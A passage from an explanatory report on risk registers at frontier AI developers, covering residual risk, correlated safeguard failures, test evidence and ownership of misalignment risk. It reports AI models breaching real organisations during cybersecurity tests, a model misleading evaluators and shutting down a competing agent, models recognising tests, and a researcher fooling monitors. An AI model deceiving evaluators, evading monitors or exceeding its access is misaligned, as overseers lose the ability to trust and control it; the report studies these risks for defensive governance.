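More bands would help if each covered losses ten times larger than the one below. Six more would take this scale from $20 million to $20 trillion. If the likelihood bands also rise tenfold, staff should add the two band numbers instead of multiplying them, because each step up either axis multiplies the risk by ten. The Winton Centre at Cambridge designed a matrix with logarithmic scales like these, and the UK used its shape in the 2020 National Risk Register. In a study the centre describes in *Which risk should I fix?*, people using the matrix answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly.

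### Ranges, scenario models and experts

A company can record ranges instead of bands. Suppose its experts put the chance of a scenario between 0.01 and 1 per cent a year, and the damage between $1 billion and $100 billion. The expected loss is then between $100,000 and $1 billion a year. This range shows how little the company knows, which a score of 5 would hide, but it may be too wide to help rank the risk against others.

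A scenario model breaks a risk into steps and estimates each one. Nuclear and aviation engineers use event trees, which follow what could happen after an initial failure, and fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to its possible causes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces step-by-step paths to harm for six risks, including cyberattack, sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control.

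The hospital entry could come from a model of this kind. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a criminal group tries the attack within a year, a 40 per cent chance that the model gives it enough help, and a 50 per cent chance that the attack then stops treatment. Multiplying these gives the inherent risk of 10 per cent. Monitoring that misses 8 per cent of attacks reduces it to 0.8 per cent. Staff can see which step contributes most to the risk and where another safeguard would reduce it most. But groups skilled enough to succeed may also be better at avoiding detection. If monitoring missed 40 per cent of those groups' attacks, the register would still show 0.8 per cent when the residual risk was actually 4 per cent, four times the tolerance.

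For steps without data, the company has to ask experts. In a Delphi survey, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Campos and colleagues suggest using one to estimate which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. The answer would connect a test score to a real harm. Experts are scarce, however, and these surveys take a lot of their time. Experts who have read the same papers may also make the same mistake. Campos and colleagues concede that the field still lacks a detailed understanding of how AI harms would occur. They also say that current methods cannot rigorously show that safeguards keep a risk within its tolerance.

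The best argument for keeping the matrix is that a company with 300 risks can't model each one, but it can sort them on a grid in an afternoon. Vatanpour and colleagues defend the matrix as a way to start and focus a discussion, provided that managers treat the results sceptically and don't base decisions on the colours alone. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and they think the people who recommend matrices should have to prove that they do.

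Using a risk matrix is defensible for ordinary risks, where an inaccurate rating may only delay a repair, but not when a low score keeps a risk from being discussed. A developer could avoid this by discussing every risk of mass casualties, whatever its score, and using the matrix only for the rest.

### Risks that never reach the register

A company can score only the risks that someone has entered in its register. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free database meant to make omissions less likely. It opened in August 2024 with about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026) now reports 1,725 categories from 74 documents. The documents overlap, so the number of different risks is smaller. Each entry links to its source, with quotations and page numbers.

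The repository sorts risks by cause and by harm. The causal categories record whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The harms fall into seven domains, such as privacy, misinformation and malicious use, with 24 subdomains.

Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a design. This is probably the repository's best use in a company, because the average document covered only eight of the 24 subdomains. Just 7 per cent of the documents covered risks from interactions between AI agents, a serious gap for companies that already run many agents. Only 13 per cent of the risks in the repository arise before deployment, although Campos and colleagues warn that a developer could lose control of a model during training.

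The MIT AI Risk Repository doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, or how one risk affects another, so a company cannot take its ratings from it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a separate survey of which risks experts expect to cause the most severe harm. Nobody has formally tested whether different outside users would put the same new risk in the same category.

A database of published risks can contain only what someone has already written down, and entries are sometimes added years after publication. A UK government paper from 2023 entered the repository in December 2025. *TASRA* (2023) instead aims for complete coverage by classifying large-scale risks according to whose actions cause them, whether those people are united and whether they act deliberately. Every harm that people cause should fit somewhere. But a category such as "unintended harm from many separate actors" includes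 dangers nobody has thought of without describing them, so a company still needs people to look for specific dangers.

Companies also leave out some risks that are well known. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He argues that whether a risk stays in a company's own framework depends on four filters: whether the company can measure it, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much addressing it would hurt the company's competitive position. He calls the excluded risks "orphan risks" and uses "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it.

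Maynard opens with OpenAI's treatment of persuasion, the use of a model to change people's beliefs. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack and weapons and rated it on its own scale from low to critical. The company dropped it in April 2025 because the revised framework covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, which had no published thresholds. In May 2026, it included a similar category, harmful manipulation, in a new framework written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, and he attributes the change to the law.

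The dates support him, at least on what companies list in public, but they are weaker evidence about internal registers, where OpenAI may have kept persuasion all along. His paper is a preprint, and he rewrote it from a version he had produced with Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, one of the companies he studies. There is also a reasonable case for a high severity threshold in a framework that can stop a release, since a company is unlikely to hold back a model over every harm it might do.

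An internal register doesn't need that threshold. Manipulation might consist of millions of small effects, none close to a catastrophe, and a company that scores each one separately will never see the total. The company can still enter manipulation in the register, assign it an owner, set a deadline for finding a way to measure it, and rate it "unknown" until then.

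## Risk before and after safeguards

For the hospital attack, the invented developer multiplied an inherent risk of 10 per cent a year by the 8 per cent of attacks that monitoring missed, which left 0.8 per cent. The general rule is:

residual risk = inherent risk × the share of cases the safeguards miss

The company compares the residual figure with its tolerance, but it also needs the inherent figure to see how heavily it relies on its safeguards. Suppose two risks both have a residual rating of 0.1 per cent, but one has an inherent rating of 0.2 per cent and the other 20 per cent. If the safeguards stopped working, the first risk would double and the second would rise two-hundredfold.

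### What "before" means

Some risk analysts reject inherent ratings because no system runs without controls. A bank could not operate without locks, passwords or staff, and people who try to imagine one with no controls will each remove different things. With every control removed, most serious risks look nearly certain, so the inherent rating no longer distinguishes between them, yet every residual rating is still calculated as a fraction of it. Defenders of inherent ratings reply that they show which safeguards matter most and should be tested first. COSO's definition of inherent risk excludes only the actions management takes specifically to reduce the risk, so the law and the company's ordinary operations still count. This leaves fewer controls to imagine away, although people can disagree about which measures count as specific to a risk.

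AI developers can run a model with its safeguards off and see what it does, so they don't have to rely on imagination to assess the inherent risk of misuse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this is standard in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer still has to say which safeguards it left out. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10 per cent a year with no safeguards, training the model to refuse harmful requests stops 80 per cent of attacks, and a filter stops 90 per cent of the rest. A company that counts refusal training as a safeguard would report an inherent risk of 10 per cent, while one that counts it as part of the model would report 2 per cent. Both have a residual risk of 0.2 per cent, but readers could compare their inherent ratings only if they knew which safeguards each company had left out.

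OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties part of its baseline to a fixed date. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021.

Inherent risk, meaning risk before safeguards, is harder to rate for misalignment because the training that makes a model useful also shapes its aims, so there is no version of the same model without its alignment. A developer can exclude external safeguards, such as monitoring and sandboxes, from the inherent rating, but the rating has to include the model's own tendencies. The rating is worth keeping for both kinds of risk if the register names the safeguards it excludes.

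### Safeguards that fail together

For example, a company might face an inherent risk of 2 per cent a year and use two safeguards, a filter on users' requests and a monitor that checks the model's answers. Each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 10 per cent of 10 per cent of attacks, or 1 per cent, get past both, and the residual risk is 0.02 per cent a year.

But if the company trained the filter and the monitor on the same examples, an attack in an unfamiliar style could get past both. Suppose a fifth of each layer's failures have a common cause, so 2 per cent of attacks defeat both layers for that reason. Each layer also misses another 8 per cent for its own reasons, and those failures coincide in 0.64 per cent of attacks. In total, both layers miss about 2.6 per cent of attacks, and the residual risk is about 0.05 per cent, more than two and a half times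 the first estimate.

The table extends the calculation to a third layer with the same weakness.

| Layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Residual risk | Joint miss rate with shared causes | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Two | 1% | 0.02% | 2.6% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.002% | 2.1% | 0.04% |

The third layer cuts the risk by a factor of ten if the layers fail independently, but only by about a fifth if some failures have shared causes, because no number of similar layers can bring the joint miss rate below 2 per cent. Halving the shared failures would bring the joint miss rate for two layers down to 1.8 per cent, lower than adding the third layer would. The company could reduce shared failures this much by training the monitor on different data or by giving the work to a separate team.

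The four incidents in Anthropic's assessment are a real example of safeguards failing together. In each one, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the open internet. Safety in such a test depends on isolating the computers and on the model's restraint. The mistake removed the isolation and made the instructions false, so a model acting on them had less reason to hold back. The filters that might have caught the attack were off, as they usually are in these tests.

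A capable model can itself cause several safeguards to fail together. OpenAI warns that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all other risks. If a new model is much better at hacking, the developer should review every register entry that relies on sandboxes or monitoring, including entries unrelated to cyberattacks.

### What a clean test record supports

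All these figures depend on miss rates, which have to come from tests. If a safeguard has no failures in n independent trials, the results support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, a bound known as the rule of three. The rule holds because, if the failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3.

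Running 300 staged attacks without a failure supports a miss rate below 1 per cent, and a company needs 3,000 such attacks to support a rate below 0.1 per cent. It can also run the 300 attacks against both layers together. If none gets through, the result supports a joint miss rate below 1 per cent, whether or not the layers' failures share causes.

The rule of three is of little use for catastrophes, since it would take 300 years without one to support a rate below 1 per cent a year. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, relied partly on the absence of major incidents in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had been in use for weeks without one. Under the rule, six weeks without a major incident would support only a rate below one a fortnight. The record is stronger evidence if small incidents usually come before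 large ones, but the rule doesn't justify that assumption about how AI systems fail.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the safeguard will work. An attacker's attempts aren't independent, because attackers see what fails, change their approach and reuse whatever succeeds. Even an attacker who learned nothing between attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, if each had a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding. Test prompts can also lack independence. If testers write 3,000 prompts from 30 templates, they may have run something closer to 30 trials, which would support only a claim that the miss rate is below 10 per cent.

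If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results don't show how it behaves outside tests, and running more of them won't help. In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR's main disagreement was that such recognition might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

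"None found" also depends on where people looked. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. The AI agent it used to choose the transcripts had missed a set that contained the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no further incidents as serious. The second search is much stronger evidence, though the scan would have missed any incident that left none of those signs.

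### Tests of real safeguards

The best-documented safeguards against misuse are classifiers, smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's outputs. Testers try to defeat them with jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request to get past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every forbidden question.

Anthropic reported early in 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype classifier without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so the company adjusted it and opened the new version to the public. 339 people then spent about 3,700 hours attacking the new version. Four got through all the levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The results don't contradict each other, because the versions differed, but a company that had assumed the first result still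 applied to the adjusted classifier would have been wrong within days.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that they were getting harder to find. For biological misuse, the time its experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This is progress, and it probably stops many amateurs. But to turn hours of expert effort into a miss rate for the formula, a developer must estimate how many attackers have the skill and patience to spend seven hours.

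Classifiers also flag harmless requests, which affects how strictly a developer sets them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a reply reprinted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that the company accepts many false alarms from its biological classifiers to miss very little. He said that biologists joke about the restrictions and that competitors use them as a selling point.

Even a good classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time, and that its rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened in retrospect. Suppose a classifier misses 1 per cent of attacks, and for eleven months of a year 5 per cent of traffic bypasses it. The average miss rate for the year is then about 5.5 per cent if attackers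 never discover the gap, and higher if they do, because they will send all their attacks through it.

There is less evidence about safeguards against misaligned models. METR's progress report for June 2026 describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can with a model that reasons in writing. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. That conclusion depends on models continuing to plan in text that monitors can read, so this assumption belongs in the register as a condition of the rating.

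### How OpenAI and Anthropic rate what remains

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, scored each model before and after mitigation on the same scale. OpenAI would release a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or lower. Using a single scale is a problem because a filter makes it harder to get dangerous help from a model but doesn't change what the model can do. Someone who stole a model rated "high" before mitigation and "medium" after it would have a "high" model.

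In April 2025 OpenAI began assessing a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a Capabilities Report, which covers whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the design of the safeguards and the evidence that they work. An internal group of safety leaders reads both, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. If a model may be hiding its abilities in tests, the framework calls for a testing method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Separating the assessments is an improvement because good safeguards can no longer lower the capability rating. But OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without saying what probability of harm would be low enough.

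Anthropic states residual risk in words. In February 2026 it rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It kept the label "very low" for Mythos Preview, a more capable model, but added that the risk was "higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

In August, Anthropic's second Risk Report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Japanese technology outlet ITmedia attributes the change to behaviour in controlled tests (*Anthropic raises its frontier AI risk rating by one level*, 2026). Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work, and in one experiment it shut down a competing agent. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating.

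The August report does treat the two parts of the formula separately. Some of its claims concern how likely a model is to be misaligned, and others how likely the safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe if it is. Anthropic calls hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does "very unlikely", and successful mitigation of it "somewhat likely". Reading these terms as 2 per cent and 70 per cent gives a residual risk of 0.6 per cent, while reading them as 10 per cent and 55 per cent gives 4.5 per cent, more than seven times as much.

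"Very unlikely" also rests on four narrower claims, none of which is stronger than "unlikely". Several moderate arguments can combine into a strong one if they are independent, but they can also fail for the same reason. Two of the four claims rely on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment of the current ones. If models have been recognising when they are being tested for some time, both claims are weaker than they look.

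METR's reviews are the main outside check on these ratings. In 2025 Anthropic rated sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was "low". The difference between "very low" and "low" hardly mattered then, but a year later it was the main news about the August report. METR also accepted "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. But in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for the risk that AI would automate research and development.

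In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the new "low" rating. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. These positions are compatible, since a reviewer can believe a conclusion for reasons other than those in the report. But METR's agreement then depends on its own judgement and does little to show that Anthropic's method would catch a risk that wasn't low.

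The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR takes no money from AI companies, although its access depends on their policies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to hold the company to its mission, could have asked for its own external review but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

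### Recording a rating

If the inherent risk is given as a range, the residual risk should be too. Suppose experts put the inherent risk between 0.5 and 8 per cent a year, and tests put the joint miss rate between 1 and 10 per cent. Multiplying the low ends gives a residual risk of 0.005 per cent a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.8 per cent, 160 times as much. The extremes are unlikely to coincide, so the true uncertainty is probably narrower. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic similarly advised developers to report statistical uncertainty and document how they configured each test, so that others can reproduce it.

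Untested safeguards should not reduce the residual risk that a company records. If the company in the earlier example had tested its filter but not its monitor, it should record a residual risk of 0.2 per cent, not 0.02 per cent. This will sometimes overstate the risk, because an untested monitor probably catches something. The overstatement is useful because it gives the risk owner a reason to pay for a test, which would correct the figure. The same rule applies to any part of a system that a test did not cover, such as traffic that bypasses a classifier.

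Every rating also needs an expiry date, and the rating should expire early if there is a new model, a safeguard changes, or someone publishes a way around one. Anthropic's August report described its models as they stood on 15 July. On 5 November, 113 days later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same day, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic,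 agreed with many of the study's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how large the effect was. If the models are improving twice as fast, a rating that used to stay current for six months now stays current for about three.

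## Who owns a risk that crosses teams

An expiry date on a rating is useful only if someone has to act when it passes. In a register, that job belongs to the risk owner, but the "owner" column often mixes up three jobs. The risk owner answers for the overall level of a risk. A safeguard owner keeps one safeguard working. An approver decides whether the company will accept the risk that remains.

In the invented register entry for the hospital attack, M. Larsen owns the risk and also runs the monitoring meant to reduce it. Suppose that in February the monitoring stops only 96 per cent of staged attacks, when the new model requires 98. With an inherent risk of up to 50 per cent a year, the residual risk could be 2 per cent, twice the tolerance. The monitoring engineer should report the 96 per cent and try to improve it. Larsen should hold the model back or find another safeguard. If the head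 of product thinks the launch is worth the extra risk, the board should decide, because it agreed to the tolerance and only it should be able to approve an exception. If Larsen held all three roles, he could miss the target, decide the miss was unimportant and approve the release, and the register would show no disagreement.

### Why misalignment has no obvious owner

One department can run most of the safeguards against misuse, but safeguards against misalignment need several teams. The training team shapes a model's aims, and the evaluation team looks for signs that those aims have gone wrong. Security staff control which systems the model can reach, the product team decides what customers can connect it to, and almost everyone in the company uses it.

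Managing a single risk can involve several teams. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects a developer's case for safety on misaligned models in high-stakes settings to include code review and internal compartments, tests of whether a model could commit sabotage unnoticed, monitoring of internal use, and evidence about the model's tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects the risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety, so the evaluation team's results would be only as reliable as the restrictions other teams had put on the model.

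Each team can also meet its own target while the total risk rises. Suppose researchers increase the number of agents with permission to change training code from 1,000 to 10,000. No team's figures get worse, because the model is no more likely to misbehave, the tests are just as good, and the monitoring misses the same share of sabotage. But there are ten times as many opportunities for sabotage.

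### Four ways to assign it

| Arrangement | Authority | Knowledge | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One executive | Can act across teams, if senior to their heads | Depends on what the teams report | Serious if the executive also runs research or product |
| A committee | Combines its members' powers, but they have to meet and agree | Broad, because members see different stages | Members may defend their own departments |
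| An owner for each model | Can hold back one model, but not change the training code or monitoring that several share | Detailed for one model, weak on shared faults | The owner usually wants the model released |
| An owner for each stage of development | Can stop work at one stage | Detailed for one stage, weak on how stages interact | Each owner can blame another stage |

Making each model's owner responsible for its risks suits release decisions, but a fault in shared training code would appear in several register entries, and each owner might wait for another to fix it. A committee can compare evidence well but is poorly suited to stopping an AI agent urgently outside working hours. Cybersecurity has a similar problem because every department has computers. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice one page summary* recommends that organisations define roles clearly and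 settle who owns cyber risk at senior level.

Choosing a single executive to own the risk involves a trade-off between authority and independence. The head of research can change how the company trains a model but has a strong interest in finishing it. A chief risk officer has less interest in the launch but may be unable to stop it. The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which one executive owns the whole risk, stage owners are responsible for its parts, a committee advises, and the board decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

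### Dividing a misalignment entry

A hypothetical developer might write this risk statement: "Because training can give a model aims we did not intend, a model we use for research could plant a hidden flaw in its successor, which would then cause serious harm after release." The head of research owns the whole entry. The table divides it into steps, with the company's estimate for each. Each estimate after the first assumes the earlier steps have happened.

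| Sub-risk | Estimate | Owner | What the owner can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training produces a model with hidden aims | 5% a year | Head of training | A training run, or the use of a checkpoint |
| Tests miss those aims | 40% | Head of evaluation | Internal or public release without a valid test |
| The model gets access to its successor's training code | 50% | Head of research computing | Any agent's permissions |
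| Monitoring and code review miss the change | 10% | Head of security | Any agent that the company isn't monitoring |
| A limited release fails to reveal the flaw | 50% | Head of product | Wider release |

Multiplying the estimates gives a risk of 0.05 per cent a year. Suppose the tolerance is 0.08 per cent. If the head of research computing opens the training code to every agent, the third estimate rises from 50 to 100 per cent and the risk doubles to 0.1 per cent, which is over the tolerance. The change might look harmless to the person making it, so the company should require the head of research to recalculate the risk before anyone widens access.

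The head of research also has to own the links between the steps, because a model that deceived the tests may also be good at deceiving the monitoring. If monitoring would miss 50 per cent of what such a model did, instead of 10 per cent, the total would be 0.25 per cent, about three times the tolerance. The head of security could have measured the 10 per cent figure correctly on ordinary models and would have no reason to report a problem.

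Any stage owner should be able to stop work without anyone else's agreement, but restarting it should require a second person from outside the team. Stopping by mistake usually just delays the work, while a mistaken restart could let the sabotage go ahead.

### Responsibilities under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice comes close to this mixture. Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* separates four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each:

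- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages severe risks.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks, and pass parts of them down to operational managers.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and carries out risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, gives the board assurance that the whole process is adequate.

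Companies may allocate the work differently, but the Code presumes that a company following this pattern has met the measure, so long as the arrangement suits its risks. Smaller companies get simpler versions.

The executive whose department creates a risk owns it because that executive can change the work. A separate executive monitors the risk to make up for the owner's conflict of interest. Banks use a similar division. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes principles under which risk management, compliance and internal audit are "control functions" with a responsibility independent of management. But Commitment 8 doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto over a release, so a developer that wants that veto has to write it into its own rules.

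The Code also calls for everyone with these responsibilities to have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power could be the hardest to get. OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power those runs need, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A safeguard owner who had to ask the head of research for that much capacity before each run would have little independence.

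### Named roles at developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer approves decisions to train or release models, reviews major contracts, oversees resource allocation and receives reports that the company has broken its own rules. The officer and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on whether its assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, and have to approve it only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already create.

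Of the three jobs, the officer mainly does the approving. The policy's governance section doesn't name an owner for each kind of risk. It does address conflicts of interest by letting staff report a breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and by allowing complaints about the officer to go to a board member.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules, and its chapter on responsibility names companies instead of people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees severe risks for EU purposes. A regulator can therefore see which company to contact, but the chapter doesn't identify who can stop a training run. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail. Under that framework, a group of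 safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. Its advice also informs the written justification for accepting a risk, which has to cover the conditions under which the justification might no longer hold.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning threshold.

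The people in named roles can change faster than the documents that mention those roles. OpenAI's framework lists the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the Head of Safety Systems, had left by mid-August 2026. By then Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness for about five months, had moved to work on AI that improves itself.

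The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Scandinaro's team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The company reportedly described this as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). On 18 August OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), it said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes the division by subject, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

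Dividing the work among teams can have an advantage. As The Next Web points out, a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers can influence what they build. But there may then be no team that sees the whole risk. This is probably a small problem for biological weapons. It is a larger one for misalignment, which doesn't fit within any of the subjects in OpenAI's statement. For example, a model that sabotaged research might use hacking skills to do it and affect self-improvement as a result. If Jain has the time and authority to compare the subjects, then OpenAI has a single executive, as in the first arrangement.

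### Outside evaluators

Ownership is even harder to assign when another company does part of the work. The evaluations in which Claude models broke into real organisations came from Irregular, a firm that runs cybersecurity tests for several developers. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, found the first three incidents the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to misalignment. Anthropic promised to monitor test transcripts more closely and check its partners' infrastructure more strictly, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

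Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. It said it had "no current open issues" and would publish advice on running such tests safely. Two days later, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had been affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Its 14 August review described fixes but gave no total number of incidents, according to *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (The Blaze, 2026).

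Google was also a client. Irregular says it told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about a single shared issue in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The developers disclosed separately, and Google did so last, in September.

Irregular controlled the test network, while Anthropic could read the transcripts of what its models did there. Anthropic attributed the error to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, which suggests that neither was clearly responsible for proving, before a run, that the network was closed. A contractor can own a safeguard such as isolation, but the developer should still own the risk because it decides whether to hand over a capable model with its filters off. Anthropic accepts this more clearly in its statement than Meta does in its own.

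In the invented register, outside testing would therefore have its own entry. The developer's head of evaluation would own it and could block any test until the contractor had shown that the network was closed. The contract would specify who watches the run, who can stop it and who warns anyone harmed. It should also let the contractor tell its other clients about a shared fault at once, since only the contractor can see that the fault is shared.

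These incidents also complicate the idea of outside assurance. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cited Irregular's cybersecurity work as an example of the assurance that developers already buy, but found little evidence that such checks cover company governance, including who can make which decisions. An internal auditor could have asked who was responsible for closing the network, even without knowing much about AI. Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to cost less than model audits and to stay valid for longer.

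### The objection about blame

If a company names one owner for a risk, it can dismiss that person after an accident while the people who set the budget and the launch date keep their jobs. An owner who expects this may hide bad news, or refuse every request to protect themselves. The objection is especially serious for misalignment, because the head of research might take the blame for a flaw that current tests could not have found.

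If the register names no owner, each team can assume that another is dealing with the risk. It is fairer to name an owner who has the power to stop work, and to record other people's decisions beside the owner's. If the head of research asks for more monitoring and the finance director refuses, the register should record the refusal under the finance director's name. It should also record any decision by the board to accept a risk above the tolerance. An investigator can then see who knew what and who chose to go ahead.

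A risk owner's formal power may still be useless if using it would end their career. The Code gives signs of a healthier culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take evidence to the authorities. An internal auditor could also check more directly by reviewing each attempt by an owner to stop something, to see whether the work stopped and what happened to the owner afterwards.

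## Risk appetite statements in banking and insurance

A risk owner can report that a risk is over its tolerance only if the board has set a tolerance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many bank boards had not set tolerances in a usable form, and some did not know what risks their banks were taking. Bank supervisors responded by asking large banks for written risk appetite statements, and insurance supervisors made similar demands of insurers.

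### What boards did not know in 2008

In 2009 the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of officials from seven countries who oversee the largest financial firms, published *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*. For the report, twenty global firms rated their own practices against 188 recommendations, and supervisors interviewed fifteen of the firms. All twenty rated themselves fully in line with the recommendations on governance roles and policies, but the supervisors thought the ratings as a whole were too generous. Most firms showed little evidence that their boards took an active part in setting the risk appetite or knew how the firm's current position compared with it. Several firms admitted taking different risks from the ones their boards thought they were taking.

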